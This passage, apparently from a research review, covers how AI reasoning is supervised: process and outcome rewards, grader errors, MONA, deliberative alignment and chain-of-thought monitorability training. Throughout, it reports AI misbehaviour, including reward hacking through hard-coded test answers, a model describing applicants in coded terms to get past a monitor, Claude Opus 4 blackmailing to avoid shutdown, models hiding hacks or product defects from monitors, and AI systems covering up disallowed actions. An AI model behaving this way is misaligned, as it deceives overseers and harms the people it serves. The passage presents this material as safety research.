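Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the base version of GPT-4, harder problems from a competition set called MATH, and far more labels. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The team mostly gave the labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by the current process reward model, because that reward model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each.

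The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time when choosing among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It did better than both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

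The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller and fairer comparison in which the large process reward model provided the labels instead of people. Small reward models trained on identical solutions did better with step labels than with outcome labels, however much data they had. Outcome labels were also more useful when they came from the large model's assessment of the whole solution than from a program that checked the answer, because the program marked some solutions correct that had reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

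These results concern choosing among solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. The experiment therefore didn't test whether rewarding good steps makes a model's own reasoning sounder.

### Why reasoning models learned mainly from answers

Despite these results, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mostly on outcomes (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The reward for an early version, R1-Zero, depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning in the designated place. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches without being given examples.

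DeepSeek had tried process reward models and found them useful for ranking finished solutions, but not worth using in large-scale reinforcement learning. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and judging whether it is correct is harder. DeepSeek doubted that automatic labels would be good enough, and human labels are slow to produce. It also expected the model to learn to exploit any process reward model, which would then need repeated retraining.

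Feedback on reasoning steps can take much more human labor. People had to read 75,000 solutions to produce the 800,000 step labels in Lightman and colleagues' data, whereas a program can grade each of the Qwen Team's 800,000 coding tasks any number of times. Process reward models also need more computing power, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), because they may have to run several times for each solution.

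The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says that badly specified process rewards are easier to hack than outcome rewards. For example, if each correct step earns a reward, a model can earn more by adding correct but pointless steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can make training unstable and produce needlessly long reasoning unless developers combine it with an overall constraint.

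DeepSeek did reward one feature of the chain of thought. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for the final model the company added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

### When rewarding answers improves reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved that feedback on answers alone can make sound reasoning more common. Suppose that 40% of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which does so 30% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean score is 0.54. An attempt's advantage is its score minus this mean, so sound attempts have an average advantage of $0.90 - 0.54 = +0.36$ and unsound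 ones $0.30 - 0.54 = -0.24$. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the score depends only on the answer.

Wen and colleagues also compared a trained model with its base model. When attempts are graded only on their answers, base models often catch up with trained ones if both get enough attempts at each problem. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

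The proof assumes that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. In the leap-year task, an honest repair might pass 90% of the time, while a hard-coded one always passes. If the model tries the honest repair 40% of the time and the hard-coded one otherwise, the mean score is 0.96, so the honest repair has an average advantage of −0.06 and the hard-coded one has +0.04. The same calculation explains why outcome training improves mathematical reasoning and why it can encourage cheating on tests.

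### How often right answers come with wrong steps

Estimates of how often right answers come from flawed reasoning vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of their right answers. It counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on a measure devised for the paper. The model with the highest rate may simply have written more, giving it more chances to make a mistake.

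In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of the chains of thought with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model ignored the text and used memorized information that happened to be correct. In other cases it made a mistake and later corrected it.

The best evidence on strong models comes from Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026). They collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In 22 of those, the answer didn't depend on the mistake, for instance because the model had already repaired it or because it was in a side remark.

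Only two right answers, or 1.3%, rested on a bad argument. One was for a question about whether a particular resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer was still right because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

For strong models working on problems like these, step feedback might have few bad arguments left to correct. But a bad argument rarely helps anyone answer a physics question, so the low rate in physics is weak evidence about tasks where cheating improves the score, such as programming tasks, where hard-coding often helps a program pass its tests.

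### Whether graders can find the mistakes

Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight language models to find the mistakes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a grader flags and the share of clean ones it passes. Telling the graders the correct answer raised this from 0.64 to 0.80. They flagged many more solutions with wrong answers, which they could do just by comparing the answers. When the answer was right but a step was false, they flagged no more mistakes than they had without the correct answer.

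Next, the team took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the graders that those answers were correct. The share of these solutions the graders flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate grader, flagged 83% of them when given no answer and 19% when given the false one. When the team supplied a false answer alongside a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged solutions the graders objected to a step in the middle of the reasoning.

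This is a problem for process supervision because developers often give graders the reference answer, as Uesato and colleagues did with their human annotators. If a grader works backwards from the answer, its step labels are partly outcome labels. Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty ones for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

Experts find it hard to locate mistakes too. Physicists checked many of the solutions, and two AI models separately debated all of them. When both groups found a mistake, they named the same first wrong step 51% of the time. This is well above chance, and either of two neighbouring steps could often be defended as the first mistake, but a reward that depends on the exact step would often differ depending on whose label it used. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, two automated checks together caught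 fewer than half of the flawed steps in correct answers.

### Process rewards for proofs

Feedback on reasoning has returned in mathematics that has no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs, using a second model, the verifier, to grade them. The verifier lists a proof's problems and gives the whole proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It doesn't score each step, but the score depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

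At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores. They noticed that it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the flaws. So they trained a third model to check whether the flaws existed, and made the verifier's reward depend on that as well. The average quality of the verifier's reviews, as scored by this checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This isn't a held-out evaluation, because the verifier was trained on the same checker's scores.

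About a quarter of the proof writer's reward depended on how accurately it reviewed its own proof, so it could earn reward by admitting a mistake. As its proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find. The team then had the verifier review each proof many times and used the objections that were confirmed on checking to label new training data. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Human experts graded the final results. On the 2024 Putnam competition, the system scored 118 out of 120, and the best human scored 90.

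*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of human labels needed. Its reward model estimates whether each step breaks or repairs the argument, so it can recognise a solution that recovers from a mistake. The model learns which steps are valid from a few step labels, and many answer labels are used to correct its assessment of the whole solution. It outperformed earlier process reward models at ranking solutions and when used in training.

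Some developers don't use step labels. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes PRIME, a method that learns step rewards from outcome labels alone. PRIME therefore can't distinguish legitimate reasoning from a shortcut that works equally well.

### Approving steps without rewarding their results

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made Ought's case for process supervision, with goals beyond accuracy. They hoped AI could help with questions whose outcomes would take decades to collect, such as the long-term effects of a policy. They also expected that it would eventually become easier for capable systems trained on outcomes to corrupt the measurements than to do the job, and that a system built from steps people understand would have less opportunity to corrupt them.

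Some proponents of feedback on reasoning steps worried that developers would abandon it, because training all the parts of a system together, as in MuZero, can nearly always improve some overall measure of performance. DeepSeek followed this incentive when it trained on answers and left the reasoning unconstrained.

Rewarding steps isn't enough to prevent gaming if each step also gets credit for later rewards, as it ordinarily does:

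$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ is the discount. A step that earns little approval can still become common if it sets up a large reward afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replaced this sum with

$$r_i + a_i$$

where $a_i$ is an overseer's approval, a judgment made in advance of how useful the step will be. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". A model trained this way can still learn long plans, but training favours only plans whose steps look good to the overseer beforehand.

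In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole task, and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then bad programs that passed them. MONA used the same rewards but gave the tests no credit for the program's success. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that earned less reward but did better on the researchers' held-out tests.

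In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to reject the English applicant. A monitor that penalised references to nationality didn't detect this. The penalty may not have caused the concealment, because the result was similar when the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality.

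MONA loses this benefit if approval depends on results. When approval of each rewritten application depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the coded descriptions came back. Developers therefore cannot use step labels computed from outcomes. MONA also cannot prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as hard-coding the expected outputs in the program. Developers have to choose steps small enough to judge, and the model still has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer.

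It may also be hard to train a good overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) revisits a third experiment, in which an agent on a simple grid is supposed to push one block into a hole but can obstruct a camera and collect the reward twice. Ordinary training produced this hack 91.5% of the time, and MONA with a perfect overseer never did. The best trained overseer also prevented the hack, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. These were small pilot runs in a toy environment, and the language-model experiments had only two steps. It is therefore unclear how well approval would work for agents on long tasks.

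### Good steps that people would reject

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that leading players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks were too small to justify the loss in performance.

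DeepSeek raised a related objection to human-written reasoning, arguing that a model which imitates people can't discover better ways of thinking. The objection applies less to grading steps, since people can often recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert could continue from each step, a model fully optimised for it will do at least as well as the expert. The model could do better, but the overseer's understanding would still limit which improvements it learned.

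Even a perfect grader of steps could judge only what the model writes, which may not reflect how it found the answer. In the leap-year task, a model that had memorized the published fix might write a flawless derivation of it. Every step would be rewarded, even if the model had used none of them to find the fix.

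## Experiments that train the chain of thought

Grading reasoning steps can improve what a model writes, but an overseer also needs the writing to be connected to what the model does. Researchers have tried to strengthen this connection by training models to imitate examples of good reasons, and by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. Developers could also score the reasoning directly during reinforcement learning. Leading developers try to avoid this, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both done it by accident.

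### Reasons to imitate

In most early safety training, developers showed a model which requests to refuse and left it to infer the rules. In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which instead teaches a model the rules and how to reason from them. They gave a model a difficult request with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy and asked it to consult the policy before answering. A second model, which also had the policy, scored the attempts, and the team kept the good ones. They then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the chains of thought and answers they had kept, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, a judge model scored the answers without seeing the chain of thought, to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. OpenAI reported that models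 trained this way were harder to trick into giving harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests.

Fine-tuning on examples like these provides a target for every token of the reasoning, so a developer can specify the reasons as well as the conclusion. The model may still not act on those reasons in situations the examples don't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with a set of fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model learns from its emails that someone is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the person up to 96% of the time. Other dilemmas give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

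The team first tried training on situations like the tests. It used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios that offered an unethical way to achieve a goal, collected responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the model resisted. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on them lowered its average rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right action.

The team then collected new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example one describing the model as deeply opposed to deception and open about its uncertainty. It deleted the instruction before training. The model still resisted temptation in every example, but it had often just ignored the temptation before and was now more likely to discuss its values and obligations. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

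In the GPT-4o-mini experiment with perfect labels, the deleted instruction had encouraged cheating, and training on the honest answers made cheating more common. The answers in the training data were acceptable in both experiments, but the accompanying reasoning strongly affected what the model learned.

The most efficient examples Kutasov and colleagues found were quite unlike the tests. In these, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gives careful advice but faces no dilemma of its own and takes no action. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to roughly 1%, about as low as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did. Much of the benefit came from the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act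 and why). Without this step, the rate was 19%, only slightly better than with no extra training.

Training on test-like scenarios didn't improve results on a broader automated assessment that resembled neither set of examples, while training on the advice conversations produced the best overall score of any experimental model in the comparison. Anthropic had a similar experience with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on test-like scenarios, the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The training had also made the tests less useful, because Anthropic could no longer infer much from a low rate of blackmail about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

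These results support only limited conclusions about the chain of thought, because Kutasov and colleagues switched off the model's private thinking in the test-like and advice examples. The model therefore learned from explanations addressed to a reader, whereas deliberative alignment included the private chain of thought in the training data. The reasoning that Claude wrote in the dilemmas did change after the advice training. A model that had argued that blackmail was justified because shutdown would end its mission now went through five options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. Its action also changed, which is better evidence than the written reasoning alone.

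### Changing what a model expects of itself

Kutasov and colleagues think that the blackmail came mostly from pretraining, and that later safety training failed to remove it. Nearly all of that safety training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. In an unfamiliar situation involving emails and a threat of shutdown, the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as a science fiction AI would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

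If that is right, a developer could help by changing the stories. The team generated documents about Claude's constitution, as well as fiction in which AI characters behave well and the narrator explains their choices. It trained a model on both before ordinary fine-tuning. A large, carefully made collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The team isn't sure what makes the stories work. It wrote many of them to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but suspects that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might work as well.

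According to the argument from evolution, training finds whichever successful motive is easiest to reach from the starting point. Natural selection had to start from the animals that existed, but a developer can change the starting point by choosing what the model is trained on. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports that identical later training can lead two models to different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave. However, the cream cheese experiment on six models found only weak evidence of such an effect, so developers may not be able to rely on it.

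A better starting point only helps if it lasts through the reinforcement learning that follows. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and trained each on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to do so throughout training. This is encouraging, but the rewards reinforced the same behaviour as the documents. The researchers don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that reward hacking.

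They also found that after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This gap between a model's knowledge of its intended character and the character it adopts remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 until the time of the study ever blackmailed anyone in the test. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had by then directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

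Lindsey's statement is consistent with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over much further than other training, in one case from advice to action, and they warned that their tests covered a limited set of situations. But a fictional blackmail dilemma also differs greatly from a real computer network, and a perfect score on the dilemma was evidently poor evidence of how a model would behave on the network. One can conclude at most that examples of good reasoning make good behaviour more common than examples of good behaviour alone do, across an uncertain range of situations.

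### Scoring the reasoning

A developer could instead let the model write its own reasoning and deduct reward when that reasoning looks bad. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this penalty can remove evidence of misbehaviour from the reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour.

OpenAI has argued that when training ignores the chain of thought, the model learns that it can think there without penalty, much as a person can think privately. Training still favours chains of thought that lead to high-scoring answers, so they tend to contain thinking the model uses. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, also at OpenAI, describe the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its most advanced reasoning models.

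In May 2026, Micah Carroll and colleagues reported that OpenAI had departed from this by mistake. Some of its reinforcement learning used graders, language models that read a rollout and score it, and some of the graders could see the chain of thought. The company discovered this when it ran a new automated system for detecting such mistakes on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of rollouts. Anthropic had also exposed the chain of thought by mistake, in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research assessed a draft of OpenAI's report in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

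OpenAI found little sign of damage. Showing graders the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on their scores. A held-out monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and it would probably have revealed a large change. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found the monitorability score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

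Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions, and its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the discovery had raised. The remaining concern is about changes too rare to affect a general score. Suppose the model mentioned in its reasoning that it wanted power in one in a thousand of the affected rollouts, or about 15 in every million rollouts across all of training, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning this goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed as readable as before and its monitorability score didn't change.

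Such a small fraction may still be a lot of training. The comparison between graders couldn't have ruled out that seeing the chain of thought changed 1% of the scores. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. This could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. OpenAI ran several experiments in which graders influenced the chain of thought, and all but one had more affected samples than any released model. In these experiments, properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded didn't change much. But some properties may change faster than others, and an occasional remark about an unwanted goal might disappear sooner than a general tone.

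Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that the training suppressed remarks of this kind. If it did, a monitor would probably still notice the model planning a harmful action, because the model would need to reason about the action itself. Developers would mainly lose evidence of a bad motive before the model acted on it, and test scores can't provide that evidence.

The chain of thought can become less informative even if graders never see it. Developers sometimes fine-tune new models on the outputs of older ones, and the new models may inherit any habits of concealment. Rewarding or penalising the final answer can also change the reasoning that comes before it. Redwood Research thinks either of these could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of the chain of thought. Yan and Hewitt never based rewards on the chain of thought, yet a monitor reading their models'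 reasoning missed most of the hacks.

### Reasoning that predicts the output

These problems suggest that developers may have to train for monitorability deliberately. They could reward the model when a monitor reading its chain of thought reaches the right verdict. But this requires correct labels for the behaviour, so it can't cover misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated. Earlier attempts also produced limited and inconsistent gains.

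*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats the chain of thought as one of many intermediate representations, like the activations in a neural network's middle layers, that the network learns because they help it produce a good output. Training shapes the chain of thought for that purpose, not to give a full account of the model's thinking, though people tend to read it that way because it is in English. A monitor can therefore use it to detect cheating when the information the monitor needs happens to survive in a usable form. That information mostly didn't survive in such a form in Yan and Hewitt's length task.

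If nobody knows what a future monitor will look for, a reasonable strategy is to keep as much information about the output as possible. Anwar and colleagues measure this with conditional mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces one's uncertainty about the output, when one has already read the prompt. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought and $O$ the output. Then

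$$I(O; Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

where each $H$ is the average remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a model responds to the leap-year bug with the sound repair half the time and the hard-coded answers the other half. Someone who has read only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about which program the model will write. If the chain of thought always describes the program that follows, reading it removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between the chain of thought and the program is 1 bit. If the description is right 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the model always writes "Let me fix the function", the mutual information is zero, even though the sentence sounds sensible.

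The same researchers had proved some of the properties of this measure in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). Let $Y$ be whatever the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program hard-codes its answers. The most accuracy that a monitor can gain from reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt is

$$\sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

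with the information measured in natural-logarithm units, each of which is about 1.44 bits. If the chain of thought contains 0.005 of these units about hard-coding, reading it can't improve accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor only if it contains some information about the output, but that isn't always enough. The information may be irrelevant, such as what the model will name its variables, or in a form the monitor can't interpret. A model that began its reasoning with "Okay" before a sound repair and "Right" before a hard-coded one would score the full 1 bit, but no ordinary reader would notice the pattern. Even when the text is clear, the monitor may judge it badly. Anwar and colleagues expect bad judgment to be the larger problem with current models, which are not very good at hiding messages in their reasoning.

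### How the training works

The training objective rewards chains of thought that make the model's own output more predictable. For each prompt $x$, the model produces $n$ rollouts, each with a chain of thought $z_i$ and an output $o_i$. Write $p_{ik}$ for the probability that the model would write output $o_i$ after the prompt and the chain of thought $z_k$. The reward for rollout $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

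The numerator is the probability that the model writes this output after the chain of thought that preceded it. The denominator is the average probability of the same output across all $n$ chains of thought. Dividing by $|o_i|$, the output's length in tokens, keeps the model from getting a higher reward just by writing longer outputs.

For example, suppose there are four rollouts, and one output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so its own chain of thought makes the output three times as likely as average, and the reward before division is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the output is equally likely after all four chains of thought, the reward is $\log 1 = 0$.

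The calculation uses the model itself to estimate the probabilities. It doesn't need labels for good or bad behaviour or a monitor's judgement, so the model gets no feedback that would help it evade a particular monitor. Anwar and colleagues also capped the reward so that a model can't do well by making its clearest chains of thought even clearer while leaving the obscure ones unchanged.

By itself, this reward would allow the model to invent a code like "Okay" and "Right". The researchers therefore penalise the model for changing what it outputs after a given chain of thought. If the original model usually wrote a sound repair after "I'll add the leap-year rule", the trained model loses reward for writing something else after the same words. The reward for informativeness applies only to the tokens in the chain of thought, and the penalty only to the tokens in the output. An automatic controller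 strengthens the penalty when the model has drifted further than a set amount and weakens it when it hasn't. The model can still invent a new code, but the penalty reduces its reward for doing so.

A simpler rule would keep the overall mix of outputs the same, but a model could follow it while changing what every chain of thought meant. This rule is also harder to calculate, because it requires considering every chain of thought the model might write.

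### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

Under the penalty, the model can still change which chains of thought it writes, so monitorability can improve in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, a model that hard-codes the answers to the leap-year task still does so, but its chain of thought now shows this. In replacement, the model becomes more likely to write a chain of thought that leads to a sound fix, so both its reasoning and its behaviour change.

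The objective favours neither route. Which one training takes depends on what the original model could already do and how easily training can reach it. Revelation shows the developer a problem to correct, as reward description training does. Replacement may correct the problem, but the objective would reward a clear plan to cheat as much as a clear plan to repair the program.

Both occurred in an experiment by Anwar and colleagues on short programming tasks. They started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed additional ones. The model's chain of thought gave a monitor almost no sign of this. They then trained copies of the model in different ways and applied the same monitor to each.

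| Training | Programs that hacked | Programs that worked | Hacks flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Informativeness without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

With the full method, the monitor caught 37.4% of hacks instead of 1.4%, and it flagged only 3.9% of programs that weren't hacks. Rewarding longer reasoning barely improved detection, even though the chains of thought were about equally long. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more hacks than with the full method but raised five times as many false alarms, and about two thirds of the programs neither hacked nor worked.

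Most of the benefit came from working programs replacing hacks. Hacks that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of the model's programs before training to about 17% after. If training had reduced hacking by the same amount without making the remaining hacks easier to detect, the figure would have been about 26%. To check the cause, the researchers exchanged chains of thought between the starting and trained models. The trained model wrote more working programs mainly because its chains of thought had changed, and the starting model would also have turned the new ones into working programs. The starting model could already solve many of the problems honestly.

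Detection rose because the model revealed its hacks more often. Disclosure was still incomplete, since the monitor missed more than 60% of the hacks that remained after training. Before training, the model often described a general solution and then submitted a program with hard-coded answers. After training, its description matched the program more often.

Anwar and colleagues found larger gains in a customer service task. Haskins and colleagues had earlier devised a way to train a model on documents so that it denied product defects and its reasoning revealed less, even though no reward had depended on the reasoning. After the informativeness training, such a model denied a defect in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%. A monitor detected 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% before the training. The model disclosed the defect in 74.6% of cases, up from 17.3%.

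### Shorter reasoning and ordinary models

Companies have a reason to shorten chains of thought, because every token costs money. A model can often omit a step and still get the right answer, but a reader may need that step to follow the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly on difficult science questions, then had another language model rate each chain of thought on how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easily a person could follow it. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

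The method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. These gains are small in absolute terms because the original loss was only about a third of a point. Rewarding longer reasoning was also competitive in this experiment, so some of the improvement may have come from letting the model write more. Length explained little of the improvement on the other tasks.

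The method also improved models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor read part of the chain of thought and predicted whether the answer would be unsafe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, although the chains of thought became shorter. A probe trained on the model's activations improved from 71% to 80%, even though the reward didn't use activations. One reason may be that before training, the model often started by planning to help with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer, which misled the monitor. It did this less after training.

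The evidence that the written reasoning had more influence on the answer after training is mixed. Cutting the chain of thought short changed the results more after training than before in the coding and customer service tasks, but not on the safety benchmarks. In an ordinary model, 46% of chains of thought after training contained at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, compared with 42% before, but the margins of error overlap widely. The chains of thought had also become longer, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage.

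A model might satisfy the objective by copying its answer into its reasoning, but removing the copies hardly changed the monitors' performance. A more serious gap is that Anwar and colleagues haven't shown how long the gains last if a developer continues training for other purposes, or whether they persist when a model tries to evade detection. They also haven't applied the method to agents that take many steps, where estimating the probabilities would take much more compute.

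The measure itself has another limit. Suppose a model has memorised the published fix for the leap-year bug and submits it every time, whatever it writes beforehand. The prompt alone then makes the output certain, so no chain of thought can make it more predictable. The measure therefore gives no reward for a flawless derivation that the model didn't use, which is an improvement on a grader that rewards every correct step, but it also gives none for an honest statement that the model remembers the fix.

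## Experiments that use a model's internal activations in training

When a model submits a fix from memory, its activations may contain signs of recall that its written reasoning lacks. A reward could depend on those signs, but most methods that researchers describe as training on a model's internals are less direct. They range from inspecting data before training to penalising the model's activations during training.

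### What a probe can establish

To build a probe for hard-coded answers in the leap-year task, a developer would collect a few hundred rollouts and label each one as hard-coded or not. The developer would then run them through the model and record the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the program. Call this list of numbers $h$. A linear probe gives each number a weight and turns the total into a probability:

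$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting the probe adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that $q$ is high for the hard-coded rollouts and low for the others, and it leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Developers usually fit probes at several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a probe on a frozen language model that estimates whether a response meets one criterion of a rubric. Fitting and selecting the probe took 500 responses and cost only about $2.43. The probe's probabilities then served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

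Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe whose scores all lie between 0.001 and 0.002 can still have an AUROC of 1. A probe used as a reward should also be calibrated, which means that about 70% of the examples it scores at 0.7 are positive.

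If a probe does well on held-back examples, the activations contain information about the label. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this doesn't show that the model uses the information. If most of the hard-coded programs in the examples concerned dates, the probe might just be detecting dates.

An intervention can provide the missing evidence. The researcher changes the activations along the direction the probe found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If pushing them one way makes hard-coding more common and pushing them the other way makes it rarer, the model is using something the probe reads. But it may also be using information the probe doesn't read, which a developer who trains against the probe would need to worry about.

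### Predicting what the data will teach

A developer can use interpretability before training to decide which data to train on. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* on Dolci, an open dataset of response pairs, each with one response marked as preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The labels don't record why a response was preferred, so the model may learn any feature that is more common in the preferred responses, including bold text.

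To find out what that might be, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. One feature might be active on refusals and another on scripture. The team grouped related features into clusters, and grouped similar training examples together. For each pairing of a feature cluster with a group of examples, it calculated

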